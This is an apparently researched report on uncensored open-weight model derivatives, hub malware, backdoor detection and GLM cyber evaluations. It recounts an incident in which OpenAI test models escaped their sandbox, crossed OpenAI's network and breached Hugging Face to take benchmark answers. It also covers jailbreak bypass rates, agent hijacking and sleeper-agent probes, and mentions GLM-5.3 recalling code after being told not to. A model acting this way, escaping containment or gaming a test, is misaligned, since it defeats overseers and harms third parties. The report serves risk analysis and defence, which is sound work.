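Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a well-chosen trigger. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 varied prompts and sees nothing wrong. They can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts like those, but they have learned almost nothing about prompts that contain the trigger. A 10,000-word vocabulary allows a trillion three-word triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take over 30 years.

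Examining a model's internal activity is more promising. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a detector that predicted almost perfectly when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. But the detector worked on prompts that contained the trigger, so it would be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking a new download before use. The researchers had also built the backdoors themselves, and backdoors made by someone else might be harder to detect this way.

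All the criminal attacks described above relied on code, scripts or templates, not trained behaviour. Attaching a program to a file may be easier and more profitable than training a backdoor. Some backdoors may also exist that nobody has noticed.

### Missing and false lineage

If a derivative's parent model had a problem, a downloader needs to know which model that was. The hub's base-model field should identify the parent, but the uploader fills it in, so it is only as reliable as they are.

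In the 10a Labs data, the exact method is unknown for about 1,300 uncensored originals, which have either no sign of a technique (21%) or no named abliteration tool (17%). The method matters because retraining can introduce new behaviour from the training data, whereas a standard abliteration tool makes a narrower change.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* also gives two figures for the share of models with no identifiable base, 4% in one passage and 6.3% in another. The larger figure is probably the better one for the whole collection, since it matches the paper's count of 777 out of 12,360 repositories. Most of the 777 were compressed copies of models with invented names, so an uninformative name at one stage can make it impossible to trace every later copy to its base.

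Records are incomplete on the rest of the hub too. Longpre and colleagues found a model's size in the hub's structured data for only 23.6% of the models they studied, and estimated most of the rest from file sizes. They also hired people to research 2,875 of the most popular models by hand, because the hub's records often omitted details such as what a model was derived from and how it was trained.

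Gaps like these make it hard to trace problems. Nguyen and colleagues used the base-model field to find 419 derivatives of the 16,977 flagged models, and scanners had flagged 43 of those derivatives. The true number of derivatives must be higher, because the field misses any whose uploader left it blank. In one family of 24 fine-tunes, only four had moved to safetensors, and scanners hadn't examined most of the family. The other 376 derivatives aren't necessarily dangerous, though. Malicious code in a pickle file isn't part of the weights, so it doesn't carry over when someone saves a fine-tune in a clean format, but a backdoor in the weights would.

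A downloader can test a claimed parent by comparing the two models' weights. An ordinary quantised copy should match its original apart from rounding errors. An abliterated model should match its parent closely except where someone edited it, and two unrelated models won't match at all. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a model card, but it requires downloading both models, and it shows where the weights differ but not how those differences affect the model's behaviour.

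### Licences that change between copies

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones as people made derivatives, often in violation of the parent's terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of the cases where a model moved into an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions that came with the model.

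An uploader can't grant rights they don't have, so changing a model's licence label doesn't change the user's rights. A business that relies on a mistaken "MIT" label could break the original licence without knowing it.

The effect of a mislabelled licence depends on the parent model. Mislabelling a copy of GLM-5.3 as MIT matters little in practice except to a company near the $10 billion threshold. The same mistake on a derivative of Kimi K3 could mislead a much smaller company, because K3's licence requires anyone who sells access to the model to have a commercial agreement. The safest approach is to read the licence on the original developer's page rather than the one on the copy's page.

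### Are uncensored derivatives riskier?

Nobody appears to have compared how often uncensored and ordinary derivatives contain malware or backdoors, so there is no measured answer.

Düzgün's scan hints that attackers favor the "uncensored" label, because all five malicious models were uncensored ones. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed uncensored copies in March, and Faisal reports that the November scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so uncensored models are probably only a few percent of the total. If attackers chose labels at random, five out of five would be very surprising. But only two accounts uploaded the five, so the pattern reflects the choices of perhaps two attackers. On these figures, fewer than one in 1,600 compressed uncensored copies was detectably malicious.

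Other attacks are evidence against this. The fake Privacy Filter, the fake Llama and the Qwen2 imitations all posed as ordinary models, and they probably reached more people. Attackers seem to use whatever people are searching for, and uncensored models are one of several popular searches.

Still, uncensored models are probably somewhat riskier, because a person who wants one usually has to trust the stranger who altered it, and often another who compressed it. An ordinary GLM model, by contrast, is available directly from Z.ai. A useful study would compare uncensored and ordinary derivatives of the same age, format and popularity, and count attacks per download as well as per repository.

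### Checking a compressed copy of GLM

Suppose someone finds a 4-bit GGUF copy of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face. A careful person might check it as follows:

1. **Look at the account.** Check the exact spelling, how long the account has existed and what else it has published, and give little weight to downloads and likes. A link from a known developer's own page is better than a search result.
2. **Follow the lineage back to Z.ai.** An ordinary copy should name Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as its base model. An altered copy should name the altered model it came from, which should in turn name Z.ai's.
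3. **Check the size.** Unsloth's 4-bit copies of GLM-5.3 take up 365 and 467 GB. A "4-bit GLM-5.3" of about 160 GB is probably GLM-5.3-Flash, or else someone has compressed it much further or removed parts of it.
4. **Look through the files.** A GGUF copy needs no installer or start-up script. If the model card says to run one, stop there.
5. **Compare the chat template with Z.ai's.** Makers sometimes correct errors in a template, so a difference isn't proof of an attack, but it needs an explanation. This check could have caught the November attacks after the templates changed.
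6. **Read the scan results and the licence.** Treat a clean scan as the absence of a known warning. The licence should be Z.ai's GLM-5.3 licence, not MIT.
7. **Pin the version and save the checksums.** Repeat the earlier checks before accepting any update.
8. **Run it in isolation first.** Use a machine with no private files or saved passwords, block its internet access, and don't connect the model to an agent that can run commands. A freshly rented machine is well suited to this, and a model this size will probably need one anyway.
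9. **Compare its answers with the official model's.** At $4.40 per million output tokens, getting 500 answers of 2,000 tokens each from a hosted GLM-5.3 costs less than $5. Large differences on harmless questions suggest poor compression, a faulty template or an undisclosed change.

For an ordinary copy, downloading Z.ai's own release and compressing it is better than most of these checks. It takes well over a terabyte of disk space, but the downloader no longer has to trust a redistributor. One member of a group could also do this and share the checksums with the rest.

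Someone who wants an altered copy can avoid relying on the redistributor in the same way if the full-precision altered model is still available, but they have to trust the person who altered it. If they compared its weights with Z.ai's and found edits in only a few layers, as they would expect from abliteration, a clumsy substitution would be unlikely. However, a small edit can plant a false answer, as Mithril Security showed.

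After all this, the downloader would have good reason to think that the file is a version of GLM-5.3 and that opening it won't run a known kind of malware. They still wouldn't know whether the model has a trigger they never tried, or how it performs on tasks they didn't test. They also wouldn't know everything that went into the original, because Z.ai publishes GLM's weights without the training data. Any backdoor planted before release could be in the official version and every copy.

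## What are unrestricted models used for?

People use uncensored models for security work, sexual role-play, fiction, private conversation, research and crime, but nobody knows what share of use each accounts for. Because nobody collects usage data from models run on home computers, the evidence comes from what users and makers say, the software they publish, and a few incidents that victims or companies chose to describe.

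### Why people want models that don't refuse

Some people find refusals annoying. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could apply for an exemption from the safeguards, but that meant waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up any exemption from Anthropic's data retention. The engineer complains that criminals can just use an abliterated model.

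But that engineer may not have needed an altered model. An ordinary open-weight model running on the engineer's own computer would have had no provider's filters, and its refusal training might not have blocked a one-line fix.

Security work is also a business. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes a start-up that removes refusals from models, which helps security teams but creates new risks of misuse. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises to:

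- red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses
- trust and safety teams, who may need examples of abuse to train a filter
- machine-learning researchers and people who generate training data
- defence and government contractors.

The company offers an altered GLM-5.3 over the internet, so customers don't need the hardware to run it. Its sales page suggests why the company thinks people want such models, but is poor evidence of who buys them.

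People may run any open-weight model at home for privacy, whether or not it refuses requests. Privacy matters more to those who want to discuss something embarrassing, and they are also more likely to have requests refused. Sexual content is the obvious example. Venice.ai, which commissioned an uncensored model from an independent producer, sells a separate model for role-play. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai charges $0.50 per million input tokens for the role-play model and $0.20 for its general uncensored model. Other fiction may need violence or cruelty that a cautious model avoids.

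Researchers want uncensored models too, for instance to study bias that safety training would hide. Teachers can use them to show what that training does. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) describes asking Claude and an uncensored model the same question in front of a class so that students can compare the answers.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated abliteration tool released in November 2025, calls safety training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). That seems doubtful if "research" has its usual meaning, since the applications people build on these models are mostly chatbots and other everyday tools. Most of the demand could still be legitimate, because it isn't illegal to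 want a chatbot that doesn't refuse requests.

In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. This research made abliteration possible. Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." He reportedly would like a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions, with researchers looking for ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

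Outside experts disagree about whether the benefits are worth the risk. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that uncensored models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He concedes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, and objects mainly to the mass distribution of ready-made copies. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, especially since nobody can control a model after its release.

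### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, and the company's staff used an open-weight model to work out what the agent had done. The agent first used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes datasets for the hub, which let it run code on one of the company's machines. It then took control of that machine, collected login credentials, and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

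Hugging Face noticed the attack because it uses language models to sort real security alerts from routine noise. To reconstruct what happened, its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, so the providers' safeguards blocked them. The company complains that these safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

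The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and used it to do in hours what would usually take days. Because they ran the model on the company's own machines, the attack data and the stolen credentials mentioned in it stayed inside the company.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with any public model, dataset or application on the hub, and it found the software packages it publishes clean. The intruder did reach some internal datasets and several credentials. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it was still assessing whether these included customer or partner data.

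At that point it didn't know which model had attacked it, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attacker was instead a combination of its own models, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test and switched off the filters it uses in its products, to measure the most they could do.

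The test environment had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an intermediary server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and took answers from its production database. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

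In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same only after Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials.

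Neither side in this case used an uncensored model from a hub. The attacker was a set of closed models whose own developer had loosened their restrictions. The defenders used Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.2, which still had its trained refusals, and Hugging Face doesn't mention needing to alter it. So the case supports having an open-weight model that runs without a provider's filters. It would support removing refusals only if GLM-5.2 had also refused the work.

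Hugging Face similarly advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run on their own machines before an attack, and adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company depends on open models, so this isn't a neutral view, but its experience is a good example of the problem.

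GLM-5.2 is about as large as GLM-5.3, so a small company would have to rent a machine to run it or use a weaker model. Closed providers could instead make exceptions for defenders they have vetted, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its own scheme of this kind. Such exceptions could prevent blocked requests, but only for organisations that apply before an attack, and those organisations would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

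### Applications on GitHub

The widest survey of what people build with uncensored models comes from 10a Labs, which searched GitHub, the main website for sharing software code. It looked for the names of 59 models, 37 terms describing applications and 21 topic tags, and added searches in Chinese and Japanese. This produced 44,705 candidates, of which 1,643 were applications that used an uncensored model or recommended one:

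| Type of application | Share | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbots | 37% | about 610 |
| Security tools | 16% | 257 |
| Document processing | 16% | about 260 |
| Sexual role-play | 5% | 76 |
| Sexual storytelling | 1% | 16 |
| Coding tools and everything else | about 25% | about 420 |

10a Labs also classified the applications by intent. It labelled 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It reports no harmless category, so even a program for summarising documents counts as ambiguous.

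The "malicious" label is also broad. It covers software designed for hacking, fraud or generating malware, but also software for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include an erotic chatbot. The security tools and the nine dedicated malware generators add up to 266 applications. Even if all of these were labelled malicious, at least 145 of the 411 applications with that label would be something else. The 25% figure therefore doesn't measure how many applications help people commit crimes.

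An AI model did the sorting once, with no human check, as in the company's count of models. Intent is hard to judge from a description, even for a person. A tool that tests a company's defences can have the same code as one that attacks a stranger, and some programmers give harmless projects menacing names.

Published code is weak evidence of use, because the program may not work and its author may be the only person who ever ran it. GitHub users can "star" projects they like, and all 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars between them, or seven each. The 109 applications built on huihui-ai's models raise that average, because they had 4,264 of the stars. The rest averaged fewer than five.

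Some developers may also have chosen an uncensored model for convenience. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to how easily developers can install it from Ollama. Someone who wants a free model for sorting invoices might choose Dolphin without caring whether it refuses any requests.

The survey also misses a lot of use. People can chat with a model in LM Studio without writing code, businesses can keep their code private, and criminals have good reason to hide theirs. The survey does give a reasonable picture of growth in public projects. Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

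An application may add little to the model it runs on. One GitHub user published a hacking assistant, with 201 stars, and a malware generator, with 25, both running on the same older Dolphin model. The user didn't alter the model further, but turned it into hacking software by adding prompts, connected tools and an interface. The stars show that people were interested, but not that anyone used the software to attack a real target.

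### Services that sell access

Paid services are better evidence of demand than code, because they have customers. Lin and colleagues searched seven public directories of AI tools and identified the models behind 188 web applications. Of these, 52 used uncensored models, for purposes including erotic role-play, storytelling, uncensored chat and hacking assistance. One, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

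Much of what the study presents as cybercrime is probably legal. Lin and colleagues count a service as malicious if it offers sexual role-play, sexual storytelling, hacking or malicious code. Sexual fiction for adults is lawful in many countries, and a company that advertises in a public directory is not hiding as a criminal operation would. However, some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children, which is far more serious. The researchers also found that at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models behind these applications were used in breach of their licences, which is for the models' developers rather than the police to pursue.

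Since the study also counts plain pretrained models as uncensored, some of the 52 services may not use a deliberately altered model.

The clearest evidence of criminal interest comes from underground forums. Lin and colleagues examined three forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build their own versions of WormGPT and FraudGPT, two commercial AI services for criminals, and shared scripts to help. A criminal can therefore use an uncensored model from a hub instead of paying for a subscription. But 32 listings is a small number, and a listing doesn't prove that anyone used a model to cause harm.

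Sexual use is much more prominent among these services than on GitHub, where it accounts for about 6% of applications. Most people who want an erotic chatbot will use a website, and the few who build one may not publish it. 10a Labs found that sexual role-play and storytelling projects averaged only 3.7 stars and looked like small personal projects. Judging by these services, companionship and sex appear to be among the largest uses of uncensored models, although no one has counted users across enough services to confirm it.

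### Attacks by people using open models

Officials have begun to report real attacks that involve open models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, designed for testing defences, let an AI model plan and carry out an attack. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

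The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks being widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC doesn't estimate how many attackers use each, or whether the open models were altered. Attackers may not need altered models, since an ordinary one might carry out many attack steps that look harmless individually.

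So far the attackers seem to have gained speed and persistence rather than new abilities. The NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses and that a typical attacker could already get the tools their AI agents used. Three weeks earlier, the agency's head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts hadn't yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. These statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI against old weaknesses, but the NCSC may also have learned of many autumn incidents only in November.

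Artex, the framework attracting most attention, also works with closed models, so an attack that uses it does not necessarily involve an open model. One of its agents built the fake Llama model that JFrog found in November. ThreatRoundup reports that the agent tested its password-stealing program on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, and so published its operator's secrets. Those secrets showed that the agent was running on GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model.

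We learn even less about real attacks from advertisements. Stokel-Walker found altered models on Hugging Face whose makers present them as built for offensive hacking, and the makers of one claim to have tested it on writing ransomware. Such advertisements and laboratory tests of what models can do are both good reasons to expect misuse, but we can't identify any victims from either.

None of these reports identifies an attack that used an uncensored derivative from a hub, but victims can rarely tell which model was involved. Hugging Face had a log of over 17,000 events but couldn't identify the model until OpenAI came forward, and JFrog could identify one only because the agent leaked its own keys. A provider can check its own records for misuse of a closed model, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on an attacker's own machine. The known cases therefore probably understate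 the role of open models, altered or not.

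## How capable are GLM models at harmful tasks, and do their safeguards hold?

GLM-5.3 can turn some known flaws in browser software into working attacks, and its safeguards did little to stop the people who tested it. In September 2026 the US government's testers rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, though the best closed models were still ahead. There is much less evidence on biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but the testers didn't check whether its answers were correct.

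### What ExploitBench measures

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write exploits, which are code that turns software flaws into attacks. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can.

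An automated grader runs the code and checks which of 16 capabilities the exploit achieved. The easiest only require the code to reach the flaw or crash V8. Harder ones give an attacker control over the program's memory. The hardest is arbitrary code execution. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* explains that this means running whatever commands the attacker wants on the target system. The score is the average share of the 16 capabilities achieved across all 41 tasks, so a model could score about 50% by achieving eight capabilities on every task or all 16 on half of them.

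The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used ExploitBench and a set of difficult hacking puzzles in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

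CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but well behind the strongest American models. It tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers couldn't use them that way, and Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. For the public, the gap between GLM-5.2 and its American rivals was therefore smaller than the table suggests.

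A difference of two or three points on ExploitBench doesn't mean much. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks later, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%.

### Which requests GLM-5.2 refuses

GLM-5.2 refuses most requests that are openly malicious, but it will help with the same kind of work when nobody mentions a malicious purpose.

CAISI wrote 30 questions about offensive hacking, including sabotage and evading defences. Many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses, so CAISI worded each question to make its harmful purpose plain. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 complied with only a small share of the questions, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

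CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it completed before refusing. It never refused. Ten tasks are too few to rule out occasional refusals, but other testers had similar results. Britain's AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its own cyber tests of GLM-5.2.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses AI risk, reported no refusals from GLM-5.2. The apparent conflict with CAISI's results is probably due to the two groups making different kinds of requests. A model trained to recognise malicious intent will refuse an openly malicious question. A technical task, such as building an exploit for a given flaw, gives much less evidence of intent because a security researcher might also need to do it. CAISI's own results changed from mostly refusals to none when it switched from malicious questions to technical tasks. A refusal rate for the model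 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the requests.

For an attacker, the technical tasks are the more useful kind. Someone who wants an exploit has no reason to explain what it's for.

GLM-5.2 did better in tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models. This resistance helps protect people who use GLM as an assistant from outside attackers, but it doesn't stop users who want to cause harm themselves.

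### Why CAISI's results are a lower bound

CAISI tested only the official GLM-5.2, with its trained refusals in place, and not an abliterated version or any other derivative made to stop refusing. It therefore calls its safeguard results a lower bound. They measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone, but a person with the weights can also modify the model.

The safeguard tests also compared American models with filters to GLM-5.2 without them. CAISI switched the American models' filters back on because customers get those models with filters, and it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as a downloader would. The results fairly reflect what users of each model encounter, but they don't show whether Z.ai's refusal training is worse than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. CAISI also didn't test Z.ai's hosted service, which may have its own filters.

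The effect of removing the refusals would depend on the task. It could make a large difference on the 30 openly malicious questions, since GLM-5.2 refused most of them and altered models usually answer. It would add almost nothing for exploit-building, because there were no refusals to remove. An attacker who wants exploits may therefore have little use for an uncensored derivative of GLM, which might even be slightly worse at building them because alteration can damage a model's reasoning.

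### GLM-5.3's exploits

GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, though its exact score varies with the tester:

| Tester | GLM-5.3's score | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | 52.1% | one per task |
| Z.ai, August | 54.4% | three per task, combined |
| CAISI, September | about 61% | best of three per task |

According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company credited the model with every capability it achieved in any of three attempts. Extra attempts can only raise such a score, so the three results are closer than they look. For the same reason, CAISI's 61% isn't enough to show that GLM-5.3 has overtaken Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in July. The comparison would be fair only if Mythos Preview also had the best of three attempts.

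GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview have similar averages, but they may also differ in how often they finish an exploit. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on 8 of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test and achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of those. GLM-5.2 reached the top tier on none and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview reached it on 21 in the benchmark's original results. The test conditions differed, but the gap is large, and GLM-5.3 seems to make partial progress on many flaws while completing fewer exploits.

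The Japanese institute first got the opposite result, with GLM-5.3 scoring 3.8%, far below GLM-5.2's 17.5%. Its staff found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted code for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that control how the model's earlier reasoning is passed back to it, and its score rose to 52.1%. GLM-5.2 improved only slightly under the new settings, to 21.0%. Four weeks earlier, the institute had concluded from its tests of GLM-5.2 that open-weight models had gained the ability to build advanced exploits only to a limited extent.

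Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 at hosted prices, or under $17 per task, and each task took less than two hours on average. The model achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 flaws, so each complete exploit cost about $97, including the cost of the failures.

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's ability. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own. In the tests, 50 of GLM-5.3's 410 attempts succeeded, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

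Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 clearly outperforms GLM-5.3. The journalists Baptista and Chen describe it as a version of Claude Fable 5 without cyber safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Z.ai reports that Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. In a separate timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so GLM-5.3 gained much less from the extra time. These figures are more believable than the ones that favour Z.ai's own model, because Z.ai had little reason to exaggerate a rival's lead.

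### Attacks on simulated networks

An attacker breaking into an organisation has to move between machines, find what they came for and recover when something fails, so a single exploit is not enough. AISI tested the older model, GLM-5.2, on a simulated company network. With a budget of about $46 per attempt, it completed an average of only 11 of the 32 steps.

Irregular, an AI security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. In those three, it broke into one application and used it to reach internal services, found alternative routes through the network, and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote its own scripts and repaired them when they failed (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, although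 GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 tasks. Irregular used Z.ai's official release, so this happened with the refusal training intact.

Success "at least once" is a fair standard for someone attacking a thousand poorly defended companies, who needs only a few successes. It is too generous for someone after one particular company, who may get caught on the first failed attempt. In AISI's simulated network, nobody was watching for intruders, setting off an alarm had no penalty, and the designers had made sure that a path to the target existed.

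### Whether GLM-5.3's safeguards hold

In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques didn't work on Claude models with safeguards switched on. The researchers conclude that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the models that did well in this comparison. It also restricts its own most cyber-capable models, so it has an interest in showing that a rival's open release is reckless. Its findings therefore call for outside confirmation. Those on the model's ability are well confirmed, because two government bodies, CAISI and the Japanese institute, both found a large improvement over GLM-5.2. The exact bypass rates come only from Anthropic, though they are consistent with Irregular's finding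 that the model refused nothing.

The comparison with Claude has the same limitation as CAISI's, since the protected Claude models may have had filters as well as trained refusals.

Even so, the bypass rates cast doubt on how effective Z.ai's two weeks of strengthening the safeguards before releasing the weights were. Any extra refusals are of little use if simple techniques get past them. Testing the model on the same requests before and after that work would show how much it achieved.

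Better refusal training would mainly affect people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company and can't change the weights. They are probably a large majority of users, given the hardware the model needs.

### From benchmarks to real targets

High scores on these tests don't mean that GLM-5.3 can break into any computer. The Japanese institute warns that ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, while a real browser surrounds V8 with further protections. An exploit that controls V8 may still be unable to escape the browser or take over the machine.

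ExploitBench also gives the model a known flaw and its patch, which shows where the flaw is. Finding an unknown flaw is a different and usually harder task. But attacks on known flaws are common and dangerous because many people and companies are slow to install updates, so ExploitBench is a fairly realistic test of the risk they face. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit in two hours, they have very little time to update before an attack is possible.

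Another benchmark, CyberGym, seems closer to testing whether models can find flaws, although its main task gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks for an input that triggers it. Z.ai reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. noze's *GLM-5.3* points to a better indication of how such skills carry over to unknown flaws. In the original CyberGym research, AI models produced 759 crashes, and people who checked them by hand found 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes.

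Another problem is that the model may remember the code it is tested on. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. It then reviewed the successful runs with the help of an AI agent. In roughly 80% of those it examined, the model had reconstructed parts of the code from memory that contributed to its answer. Sometimes the remembered code gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already worked out.

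This makes the test a much weaker measure of skill. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. That doesn't work for a flaw that was already in the original, because the memorized version contains it too. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem, since the memorized code is in the model's weights. Irregular had seen closed models do the same thing, so this isn't unique to GLM.

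The 80% figure applies only to the test with planted flaws, in which the model broke no rules. It doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 cheated in the 13 attack scenarios, or that 80% of its ability is memory. The word "cheated" in Pogorelec's title fits a third experiment, in which GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code from memory after Irregular told it not to. This failure to follow instructions is a warning to anyone who plans to give the model access to important systems, for any purpose.

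ExploitBench could have a similar weakness. The software flaws it tests are public, and the model may have read published analyses and exploits for some of them in training. The Japanese institute couldn't tell how much of GLM-5.3's performance came from memory, but the grading program ran the exploits and confirmed that they worked. An attacker could still use a recalled exploit, but it is weaker evidence that the model could exploit a new flaw.

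Tests can also understate a model's abilities, as the Japanese institute's first run did. Its staff had reason to be suspicious because a new model had done far worse than the old one, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. Attackers can try different settings for as long as they like and give the model better tools than the testers did. The institute therefore warns against treating a model's failure on a test as proof that it lacks an ability.

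GLM-5.3 probably helps attackers meaningfully when they target known flaws and badly defended networks. There is much weaker evidence that it could find new flaws in well-defended software and exploit them unaided.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities. Security teams have to find flaws before they can fix them, and building an exploit is a standard way to check that a flaw is serious. Anthropic also accepts in its critical analysis that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. The partners with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, so a model of roughly similar ability could be very useful to organisations without that access.

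GLM-5.2 was already good at some of this work. The security company Semgrep tested how well models detect a common website flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing a number in a request. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that combines how many real flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct, while Claude Code scored between 32% and 37%. The test was narrow, and a score of 39% means GLM-5.2 still missed many flaws, raised many false alarms, or both. The comparison was with Claude Code, so it doesn't support the claim in the article's headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs.

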